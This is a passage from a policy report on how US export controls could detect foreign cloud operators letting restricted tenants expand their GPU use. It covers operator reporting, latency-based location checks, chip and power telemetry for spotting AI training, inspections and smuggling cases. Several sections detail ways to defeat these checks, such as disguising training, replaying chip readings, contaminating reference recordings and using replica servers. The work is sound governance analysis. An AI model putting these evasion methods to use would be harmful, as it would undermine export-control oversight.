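| Operations at 40 per cent utilisation | 2 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Other GPUs with an unidentified user | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

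The operator has 2,000 GPUs throughout, so an inventory alone would show no drift. The corrected figures show that the parent had five times its baseline capacity and used about fifteen times as many GPU-hours. They also show that the operator supplied more than 12 million TPP to a D:5 company without a licence under § 744.24. The operator would have to take back at least 243 GPUs until it had that licence.

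Even the uncorrected report would have given BIS good reason to call the operator, because it shows one D:5 parent just below the second warning level and 400 GPUs with no known user. If the baseline had allowed no unidentified users above 100 GPUs, the operator would have had to ask the reseller about those 400 in June.

### Costs, secrets and false figures

The report would take more work than official estimates suggest. BIS expected its January 2026 rule to bring in 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of work, or about 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in the form, but hardly enough to trace the owners of every remote user.

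An operator with 2,000 GPUs could probably afford the work. If compliance staff and an auditor cost $300,000 a year, which is only a guess, that would be less than 1 per cent of its $35 million revenue, but about 17 per cent for an operator with 100 GPUs. BIS could exempt operators too small to cross the threshold on their own, although it would then miss customers that combine GPUs from many small operators.

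A licence could also require less detail about small tenants. Heim and Egan note that know-your-customer (KYC) checks cost financial companies in the United States and Canada an estimated $56.7 billion in 2022, but banks have to check far more customers than a compute scheme would cover. If detailed reporting started at 379 H100s, an operator with 2,000 could have at most five parent companies above the threshold at once. The operator could report the rest as totals by country, provided it had first checked which tenants shared a parent company.

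The risk of exposing trade secrets is a stronger objection. A list of large tenants would be valuable to a rival cloud company, and a sudden rise from 200 GPUs to 1,000 could reveal that a developer had started training its next model. BIS normally keeps licensing information confidential, but foreign tenants may not want the US government to have it either, and a central collection would attract hackers. To reduce these risks, the operator could identify tenants by code in routine reports and give BIS their names only when a parent company passed a warning level.

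Tenants' privacy is easier to protect if the report covers only ownership, GPUs and hours, because the operator then doesn't have to inspect code, data or models. Ownership records can still contain personal information, and a European operator would need a lawful basis for sending owners' names to an American agency. Some tenants will object on principle and move to an operator with no such duties, possibly one that uses Chinese chips. If the requirement applied to only a few operators, they would therefore lose customers and BIS would learn little from their reports.

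False reporting is the hardest problem. An operator that knowingly serves a prohibited tenant will probably lie about it, and an honest operator may repeat a lie from a tenant or reseller. Reports still make deception harder, because false figures have to agree with invoices, customs data and electricity bills. A signed statement also gives prosecutors something specific to disprove. Measurements from the chips could help check some of the figures, but they would not show who ultimately owns a tenant.

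The reports are most useful when BIS can combine them across operators. If a D:5 company stayed under the licensing threshold by renting 757 H100s from each of five operators, all five would report it as above the second warning level, and BIS could calculate the total. Heim and Egan suggest that cloud companies could find such customers themselves through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names that two lists share. This method works only if the operators have traced their tenants to the same parent company. A company that rented 200 GPUs from each of ten operators would stay below the first warning level at all of them, so BIS would also need the country totals to notice the growth.

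Advance notice of a major change at a large data centre is probably worth a cost of around 1 per cent of revenue. At present, BIS may learn of such a change from a newspaper, if at all. Reports help only if someone reads them, and the Commerce Department once stopped reviewing supercomputer logs that it had a right to see. If 200 operators filed every quarter, BIS would receive 800 reports a year, most of them showing no important change. Software could pick out those in which a parent had passed a warning level or many GPUs had no identified user, so that officials could focus on these.

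## Measuring where GPUs are and what they do

An operator's reports may be mistaken or dishonest, so BIS needs other evidence to check them against. Instruments and software can help show where the GPUs are, how many work together and what kind of computing they do, but they can't show who owns the company using the GPUs. Methods for checking location are the most developed, although location matters least for drift, because a GPU can stay in the same rack while its tenant and workload change.

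### Estimating location from signal delay

A latency check estimates a GPU's distance from a trusted server by timing the GPU's reply. The server, which is at a known address, sends the GPU a random number. The GPU signs the number with a secret key stored in the chip and sends it back, and the server verifies the signature and records the delay. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

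Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. Half the round trip is the journey out, so:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the GPU within 1,000 km. If the server is in Singapore, the GPU could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta but not in mainland China. The check doesn't show whether the GPU is in Malaysia or Indonesia, and moving it from one to the other is a reexport.

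The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because cables bend and every router adds delay. In NVIDIA's test of training across two sites, the round trip between Chicago and Ashburn took 21 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 2,100 km, about twice the real distance. Several servers in different cities can narrow the area, since the GPU must be inside all of their circles.

An operator can make a GPU seem further away than it is by delaying its reply, but can't send the reply faster than the cable allows. A GPU in Shenzhen therefore can't easily appear to be in Kuala Lumpur. Radio links are a partial exception, because their signals travel faster than those in cables, at nearly 300,000 km a second. A cautious verifier would assume that speed, which raises the distance limit from 1,000 km to 1,500 km.

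The greater danger is theft of the secret key. Anyone who extracts it from the chip can load it into a small device near the server, and that device can then reply in place of a GPU on another continent. A missing reply is also hard to interpret, because the GPU may be in China, in storage or broken.

### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's own tool for this purpose, Fleet Intelligence, began in 2025 as an option for customers. A small program on the customer's servers collects data on the GPUs' health, integrity and inventory. Fleet Intelligence combines these data with latency and other measurements to estimate where the equipment is, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. By the end of November 2026, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

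On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it "will require" the tool for neoclouds outside the United States. The announcement gives no starting date, although EconoTimes describes the requirement as already in force. It may also be unclear which companies count as neoclouds. Indosat, for example, supplied INF Tech but is a telecoms company.

NVIDIA can enforce the requirement commercially. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Operators have a strong reason to comply if they want more GPUs, but a weaker one if they already have all they need.

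NVIDIA says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". The customer being audited therefore runs the program that produces the evidence. A dishonest customer might try to give the program false readings, although a latency check with a well-protected key would be harder to fake. NVIDIA's announcement gives no margin of error for the location estimates, so outsiders can't judge whether they are accurate to a city or only to a region.

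Fleet Intelligence should help most with smuggling. If 500 of an operator's 2,000 GPUs disappear from the inventory, NVIDIA can ask where they are. But if a tenant goes from using 200 of the GPUs to using 1,000, the inventory and locations stay the same, so they wouldn't reveal the change.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Under that version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment on covered chips exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", as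 far as is practicable with techniques feasible on the day the Act becomes law.

The Act wouldn't necessarily require latency checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the GPU as possible mechanisms. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, says that one of these could be enough and that the Commerce Department would choose. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random, so an operator could prepare for them.

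The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in private that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Fleet Intelligence is strong evidence that tracking is possible, but it doesn't establish how reliable tracking is when an operator resists it.

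The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the text includes the Act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to final votes in both chambers.

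If the final text keeps the one-year deadline, the Commerce Department will have until about December 2027 to impose the requirement. The March wording applies to chips that companies export or transfer, so it may not cover GPUs that are already installed and remain with the same operator. The requirement is also meant to detect diversion to forbidden places, so an operator could fully comply while letting an unexpected tenant use most of its GPUs.

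### How many chips work together

An inventory is the most direct way to measure capacity. A verifier can have every GPU at a site sign a fresh number at the same moment, then compare the signatures with the shipping records. Checking all sites at once prevents an operator from counting the same GPUs twice. If an operator that imported 2,000 H100s returns 1,960 signatures, it has to account for the other 40 GPUs.

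A signed inventory can't show that it is complete, because an operator could leave out chips bought second-hand or from a supplier with no signing system. The inventory also counts the GPUs at a site without showing how many of them one tenant can combine.

Network records can provide evidence of what exported GPUs are being used for. Records of switches and cables show which servers can exchange data quickly, and traffic counters show which ones do. Regular exchanges throughout a group of 1,000 GPUs suggest that they are training one model instead of running separate copies of a chatbot. The counters are less informative when a customer trains a model across several sites that rarely exchange updates. The operator also normally controls the switches that produce the records, so it could alter them.

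Electricity use gives a rough check on an operator's GPU inventory without relying on the operator's software. Suppose an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts at full load. An operator with 2,000 of them then needs about 3 megawatts. If its site regularly draws 6 megawatts, it probably has other equipment not listed in the inventory. Newer chips complicate the estimate because the same 3 megawatts could support considerably more TPP.

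Turning electricity into a number of operations is much harder, because the energy that an operation needs depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work an operator could fit into a power reading that still looks honest. Leaving aside uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, the energy limit is:

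hidden work = declared utilisation × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose the declared work uses 40 per cent of the machine's full capacity, each declared operation uses between 1 and 1.4 units of energy, and a hidden operation uses at least 0.5. The operator can run the declared work at 1 unit per operation and use the saved energy for hidden work, which can take up to 0.4 × (1.4 − 1) ÷ 0.5 = 0.32, or 32 per cent of full capacity. The meter records only total energy, and an honest but inefficient operator could have reached the same total.

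In the worst case, hidden work could equal 116 per cent of capacity, based on measurements from Nvidia's A100 chips. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a shorter number format that runs faster than the declared one. This is an upper bound that a real operator might not reach, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use did hide work equal to at least 41 per cent of capacity. The bound fell to 5.9 per cent when the verifier could rerun the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions.

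If the same percentages applied to 2,000 H100s, the operator could hide work equal to the full output of 820 GPUs in one case and 118 in the other. The first figure is above the 757 that a D:5 company may use without a licence. A power meter is therefore a weak check on total computation unless the verifier also knows much about the declared work.

Analysts can use satellite images to estimate how many GPUs a data centre could run, without access to the site. They count the cooling units outside, estimate how much heat the units remove and work out how much electricity the site could use. If there are 20 units and each removes 1 megawatt of heat, the site could use about 20 megawatts, enough for about 13,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each. If each unit removes a quarter less heat than assumed, the estimate falls to 10,000. The site may also have fewer GPUs than estimated because its halls are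 half empty or hold ordinary servers.

Images taken months apart can show new buildings, substations and cooling equipment, which helps track the growth of very large sites. They are much less useful for tracking an operator with 2,000 H100s, whose 3 megawatts of equipment can fit inside part of an ordinary data centre. They also do not show when a tenant takes a larger share of the GPUs already installed.

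### Why a chip can't identify the tenant's parent

A GPU's sensors record physical conditions such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. If a French retailer and the French subsidiary of a Beijing company run the same program, the readings can be identical. More precise sensors wouldn't distinguish the two companies, because ownership doesn't affect how much electricity a calculation uses.

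To identify the tenant, an investigator has to go through several records. The operator's scheduling software shows which account had a given GPU at a given time. The billing system links the account to a customer, the contract gives the customer's legal name, and company registers may identify its ultimate parent company. An error or a lie at any step can prevent the investigator from identifying the tenant.

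Login addresses are weaker evidence. A connection from Beijing might come from a travelling employee of a German company, while a Beijing company's staff can connect through a server in Singapore. The bank account used to pay the invoices is harder to disguise, but a subsidiary can pay from its own local account.

Measurements can still reveal that the records are incomplete. If the operator billed its customers for 200 GPUs in July but the counters show that 1,000 were busy, somebody used the other 800. Network traffic may also show that two supposedly unrelated tenants are working on one job, if their servers exchange large amounts of data in step. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises verifiers to assume that a cloud company's many customers may all be acting for one party, and warns that such customers can split a job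 by running its parts at the same time or one after another.

### Telling training from inference

Whether a tenant is training a model matters if the licence covers only inference, or if the operator told BIS that the GPUs would run a finished service. Training leaves a different physical trace from inference. During inference, data go through the model once in a "forward pass". Training adds a "backward pass", which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the parameters. Training on a text therefore takes roughly three times as much computation as running inference on it.

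Nvidia's chips already provide readings that can distinguish training from inference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and trained a program to recognise training, inference and other work. The program was right 98.2 per cent of the time, detecting 98.9 per cent of training but wrongly flagging about 3 per cent of non-training work as training.

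An external sensor can identify workloads nearly as well without using the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on previously unseen models. The parameter update was especially easy to recognise because the chip spends that time moving data, which briefly lowers its power draw.

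These programs learn from examples of forbidden work, whereas a "signature check" learns what the permitted work looks like and raises an alarm when something differs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a signature check on 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200. The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, and found all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work.

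A signature check suits an export licence better than a general classifier does, because both the check and the licence start from a declared use. Inspectors could record the GPUs' activity while the operator ran its declared chatbot, then watch for departures from the recording. But when Kimpson left one ordinary part of inference out of the reference recordings, the check flagged every sample of it, so even an honest operator might need a new recording after updating its chatbot.

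A single meter might cover a whole building. In large training runs, the GPUs calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a method that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and needed only two meter readings a second. This result comes from simulated power data, whereas the H200 tests used real chips. In the simulations, other loads with a similar rhythm could also set off the alarm.

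Network traffic can also help show how GPUs are being used. O'Gara and colleagues' *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests identifying the largest training runs by the number of chips, their steady use and how they communicate, using readings from the chips or the network switches. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several GPUs was harder to hide than training on one, partly because the GPUs communicate with each other.

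All these methods are designed to detect training, so they can't be used to determine what a model is for. The tests also don't show whether a detector could be used to enforce the November 2026 rule's exemption for recommender systems, because companies train those models too.

### What happens when users disguise the work

Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds improving their detector and looking for ways to defeat it. They tried 20 families of disguise, such as lowering the chip's activity, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing small amounts of training into inference. After the detector learned from other disguises, it correctly identified an average of 92 per cent of work that used an unfamiliar one. It identified at least 99.6 per cent when the training ran on several GPUs.

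The hardest case was an opponent that had a copy of the detector. It trained its model until the copy began to flag the training, then switched to other work. This initially escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time. After being trained on similar attacks, the detector caught between 43 and 87 per cent of the new ones. A verifier therefore has good reason to keep its detector secret and change it regularly.

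Gargiulo and Kulp added 680 recordings of disguised training. Their improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of three kinds of disguise that it had not been trained on. The fourth kind ran LoRA, a training method that changes only a small set of added parameters, between long periods of inference. The detector caught 48 to 88 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. An extra rule for detecting the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 per cent but caused some additional false alarms on recordings that had not been used to set the rule.

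Disguises also slow training, by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. If the largest loss applied to all 2,000 GPUs in the earlier example, they would train about as fast as 610 GPUs without a disguise. In Kimpson and colleagues' building-level simulations, the most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. This concealed up to 73 per cent of the five-minute observations, but the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a day. In small experiments, training this way needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

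These drawbacks matter more for a large training run than for a small one. A developer that needs 1,000 GPUs for a year may not be able to afford twice as many, but a company that only wants to spend a few days adapting an existing model, often with LoRA, can accept the delay.

An operator may find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to disguise the work. If inspectors use a signature check, the operator can secretly run training while they make their reference recordings. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm level, the check missed all of the training in one test and gave no sign that it had failed. Inspectors can test the equipment by running known training, but the equipment would still have passed that test in this case. To prevent such tampering, inspectors would need to control what the GPUs run during the reference recordings.

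The operator's software can report false readings from the chip itself. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator could record the readings from an approved chatbot and replay them during training. A tenant normally can't do this, because it controls only its own programs. Chip readings are therefore quite good evidence for an honest operator checking its tenants, but poor evidence for BIS checking the operator.

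### Meters and limits inside the chip

Protected hardware could make the readings trustworthy. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements. The monitoring program must read the counters through a path the operator can't alter. The chip must sign the readings so that nobody can replace or replay them. The system must verify at start-up that the monitoring program is genuine.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a related idea, compute accounting, in which meters on the chip count clock cycles or another measure of activity. BIS could compare a signed total from the chips with the GPU-hours an operator reports. The total would measure computation over time, which the November 2026 rule's limit on capacity doesn't do.

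A chip could also enforce a limit on its use. Under one proposal, "offline licensing", the chip's built-in software would need a signed permit to keep working, which could expire after a set amount of use. If BIS approved 200 GPUs for 30 days, the operator would receive 144,000 GPU-hours. A tenant using 1,000 GPUs would exhaust those hours in six days, and the operator would have to request more. But the limit would apply to chips, not parent companies, so the operator could give all the hours to a tenant that BIS had never considered.

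Such hardware is some way off. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that protected paths for reading the counters, and monitoring software that can prove it is genuine, do not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the most ambitious design, FlexHEG, as at an early stage. FlexHEG would let a chip prove that it had followed agreed rules, including that it had not performed certain operations. Adding protected hardware to future chips wouldn't change the chips already in data centres, though software updates might improve some of them.

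| Method | Stage of development in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location and inventory software | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs |
| Training detection from chip readings | Tests on up to eight GPUs at a time |
| Training detection from an outside current sensor | Tests on single H200s |
| Training detection from a building's power | Simulation |
| Protected meters and usage limits | Proposals and early designs |

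Protected meters would monitor the boundary between training and inference, which may be less clear by the time the meters are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may become harder to separate as models do more computing while they answer and as methods of adapting them improve. A meter that counts all computation would be less affected by this change than a detector that looks only for training.

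### What a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means

Because most tenants are honest, even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can flag more honest tenants than dishonest ones. Suppose it checks 1,000 tenants once, and 10 of them are training without permission. If it catches 90 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 990, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 10 false ones.

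| Tenants training without permission | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 1 of 1,000 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |

Repeated checks make this worse. If each weekly check has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest tenant's chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41 per cent

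About 400 of the 990 honest tenants would come under suspicion. In practice the alarms would probably be less evenly spread, because a tenant with unusual but lawful work would set them off repeatedly. Many tenants would then avoid suspicion, but a few could face serious difficulties.

If continuous monitoring raised one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, the rate in Kimpson's test, the operator of a 2,000-GPU data centre would get about 5,500 a day. That rate is imprecise because the test produced only one false alarm, but the operator's staff could not investigate even 550 a day.

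Verifiers can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, though this delays the warning. With a whole day of readings, the building-level method has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run, or about one false alarm a day among 990 honest tenants. A verifier could also require a second sign, such as a sudden rise in the tenant's GPU-hours, before asking any questions. If two tests each wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest tenants and their errors were unrelated, only 0.01 per cent would be flagged by both.

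An alarm is therefore a reasonable reason to ask the tenant about its work, but a poor reason to cut off its access and a very poor reason to penalise it.

### Security holes, surveillance and trust

Attackers can target a monitoring system. They could keep smuggled GPUs working by stealing the keys for issuing permits, or might shut down a hospital's servers by blocking its permits. The risk is much smaller if the system only takes readings and cannot stop the chip. If the system enforces usage limits, designers could make the GPU slow down when a permit expires instead of stopping at once, and could require more than one organisation to sign each permit.

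Instruments may also reveal far more than an inspector needs. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from chips to expose the structure and weights of models, and other work that reconstructed users' text from a model's internal activity. A foreign government might reasonably suspect that an American sensor on its companies' servers was intended for spying.

Collecting less data would partly protect commercial information. Rahman and Tajdari's readings, taken once a second, contain no code, weights or training data. Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy fell only from about 97 to 95 per cent when they kept one reading in every 256. A verifier could use the coarser data, process them at the site and pass on only the result. Even a yes-or-no result would reveal some commercial information.

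Customers' loss of trust is harder to fix with engineering, because some tenants will avoid American monitoring even if the readings are harmless. NVIDIA decided to apply its requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States, so any one of them could gain less by refusing. This doesn't help them compete with American neoclouds, which are exempt, or with suppliers that have no tracking.

The least intrusive measurements are among the most useful for detecting drift. Signed counts of how many GPUs are busy and for how long would make it harder for an operator to falsify its billing records and hide a tenant's growth. Detecting training is more intrusive, and is worth doing mainly where a licence distinguishes training from inference.

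## Inspections, host-country controls and penalties

If BIS suspects drift, it can ask the exporter or operator for records, send an official to the data centre, seek the host government's help or bring in the Justice Department. A sensor reading or a quarterly report may start an investigation, but BIS usually needs documents or witnesses before it can penalise anyone.

### How an end-use check works

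BIS makes some end-use checks before it decides on a licence application and others, which it calls post-shipment verifications, after delivery. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (2026) describes both as ways to prevent the "diversion or misuse" of controlled items abroad. Only post-shipment verifications can find drift beyond the use that the licence anticipated.

BIS chooses which sites to inspect mainly by risk. A new company that suddenly orders thousands of GPUs is more likely to be inspected than an established university. A tip, a gap in the export records or a licence condition can also lead to a visit.

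US officials can enter a building in another country only if the operator lets them in and the host government allows the visit. Local officials sometimes come too, as Singaporean officers did at Megaspeed in June 2025. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which names parties whose good faith it could not confirm. Exporters can't use licence exceptions for companies on that list. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List.

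At the site, the official looks for the equipment, compares serial numbers with the export records and asks what the machines are for. If everything matches, the result is favourable. If the equipment is missing or misused, the result is unfavourable. Sometimes the official can't tell, and the check is inconclusive. The findings of a House bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, mention watch lists, loss of export privileges and criminal action as possible results of a failed or inconclusive check.

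### Checks, officers and money

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. All but 54 took place after shipment. The checks covered every kind of controlled item, so only some were at data centres. BIS also processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or about 17 for each post-shipment check.

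Export control officers, whom BIS posts to US embassies and consulates, made about 88 per cent of the checks. Axios (2025) reported that BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025 and wanted 30. It had 25 when it drew up its budget request for fiscal year 2027, and the request would raise the number to more than 65, according to an article on Mondaq. The whole request was for $450 million, up from $235 million the year before, and included 290 more enforcement agents, according to another Mondaq article.

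If 12 officers made about 1,620 checks in a year, or about 135 each, 65 officers could make nearly 9,000 at the same pace. That estimate is probably too high for data centres, where a proper check takes longer than finding a machine tool on a factory floor.

Other US officials carried out the remaining checks, and their training may be weaker. In an audit of firearms exports, GAO found that BIS had given no guidance to the trade-promotion staff who did some checks, so BIS could not be sure they were qualified or impartial. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, although its funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024. More officers will help with drift only if some of them can interpret a data centre's records.

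### Counting servers and finding tenants

Suppose an operator keeps its 2,000 H100s in 250 servers, with eight in each. An official visits in March, when a tenant is using 200 of the GPUs, and finds all 250 servers. By September the same tenant is using 1,000. A second official again finds 250 servers with the right serial numbers. Both visits produce a favourable result.

The machines look the same whoever is using them, so the official has to find the tenant through the operator's scheduling software.

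An official can pick servers at random, have the operator show which account is using each one, and trace each account to a contract, an invoice and an owner. If one tenant has 125 of a site's 250 servers, a random sample of ten will miss it less than once in 1,000 visits. If the tenant has only 25, the sample will miss it about a third of the time. The official should also ask for records from a few earlier dates, because an operator with advance notice of the visit could move a tenant elsewhere for the day.

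The method depends on honest records, and it identifies only the reseller if the operator doesn't know the reseller's customers. The official also needs a right to see the records, which a licence condition can provide. Without that right, the operator may refuse to show customer data, perhaps for good legal reasons.

### The dummy servers

Recent prosecutions show that even a count of servers can be wrong. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in Taiwan and an outside contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that an unnamed South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user, and that a logistics firm then repacked many of them in unmarked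 boxes and sent them to China.

Supermicro's compliance staff had become suspicious and held up some shipments. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, the defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

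For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers, some of which they reused for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspectors came, the contractor and a broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then moved them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The Justice Department says they did this "in an attempt to pass" the inspection, which leaves open whether it worked.

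An inspector could have exposed the replicas by switching on a random sample and having each GPU sign a fresh number with its secret key. The storage was also a warning sign, because GPUs lose value quickly and an honest buyer has little reason to leave thousands of servers in boxes for months.

The inspection also came late. Prosecutors say that about $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, roughly seven months before the Commerce Department's visit. Because the servers had already left, the visit could at best have produced evidence of a crime.

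The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. On 8 December, a superseding indictment added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that some of the diversion was for Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors say that Shao used his own companies to hide who had ordered the servers, and that one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reported.

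The new charges link Megaspeed to smuggling more directly than anything else made public so far, but they don't prove the link. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) notes that prosecutors have charged neither Megaspeed nor Supermicro. Supermicro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025. Shao and the Taiwan manager are fugitives.

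### False papers

Other cases centre on documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes a company owner who allegedly used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send GPU servers to China. In another case, a man allegedly signed an end-user certificate for a Thai company while trying to order 500 servers. The Department says the deal failed, as an earlier one had. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said its checks had worked.

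Between President Trump's return to office and mid-November 2026, prosecutors charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the US Department of Justice. The cases described here all concern hardware sent to China or attempts to send it there. Prosecutors can support such charges with shipping records, missing machines and messages about deliveries. If a tenant's share of installed GPUs grew without a licence, prosecutors would have to rely mostly on contracts and usage logs, and also prove that the growth broke a rule.

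### Tips and voluntary disclosure

Tips could be especially useful for finding drift, because the people who know about it are the operator's employees, such as the engineer who assigns the servers, the salesperson who negotiates the larger lease and the accountant who sends the bill.

Rewards could encourage such people to come forward. A US Treasury programme pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of penalties above $1 million, but it covers money-laundering and sanctions cases, so a tip about GPUs may not qualify. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, proposed similar rewards for export-control tips. An informant could receive about $1.8 million to $5.3 million from a $17.5 million penalty.

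A reward that depends on a fine, however, does little for an engineer whose employer has no assets in the United States to pay one. It also offers nothing for reporting lawful drift in use, even if BIS would want to know about it before renewing the operator's access to chips.

The operator can also report itself. Under penalty guidelines that BIS revised in September 2024, a company that discloses a violation before the government learns of it generally faces half the starting penalty. The table applies the guidelines to the earlier example, a one-year lease of 1,000 GPUs for about $17.5 million, and treats the lease as one violation.

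| Type of violation | Starting penalty if the operator discloses it | Starting penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to $8.8 million | Up to $17.5 million |
| Egregious | Up to $17.5 million | Up to $35 million |

BIS can then raise or lower the figure. It can also treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason for a harsher penalty. A company that fears criminal charges has to approach the Justice Department separately.

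Disclosure works best when the violation was a mistake. If an operator learns from a reseller that an unnamed customer belongs to a Shanghai company, it has a good reason to report this, because the records will probably come out anyway. Halving a large penalty may not persuade an operator that hid the customer on purpose, since reporting would mean confessing to a possible crime.

### What host countries can do

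Host governments can enter data centres on their own territory, so they could enforce limits on tenants more easily than BIS can. But most of their current rules apply only when goods or technology cross a border.

| Place | Main controls | Do they cover moving GPUs? | Do they cover a new or larger tenant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Permit and advance notice for US AI chips | Yes, when chips leave or pass through | No |
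| Singapore | Customs and fraud law | Yes, if someone makes a false declaration | Only if someone lied about the user |
| European Union | Export licences and end-use controls | Yes, when chips leave the EU | Generally no |
| United Kingdom | Export licences and end-use controls | Yes, when chips leave the UK | Generally no |

In July 2025, Malaysia began to require a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. It acted under US pressure to stop chips reaching China, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Malaysia intercepted that shipment on its way from another Asian country to a third, with papers that called the servers electric components.

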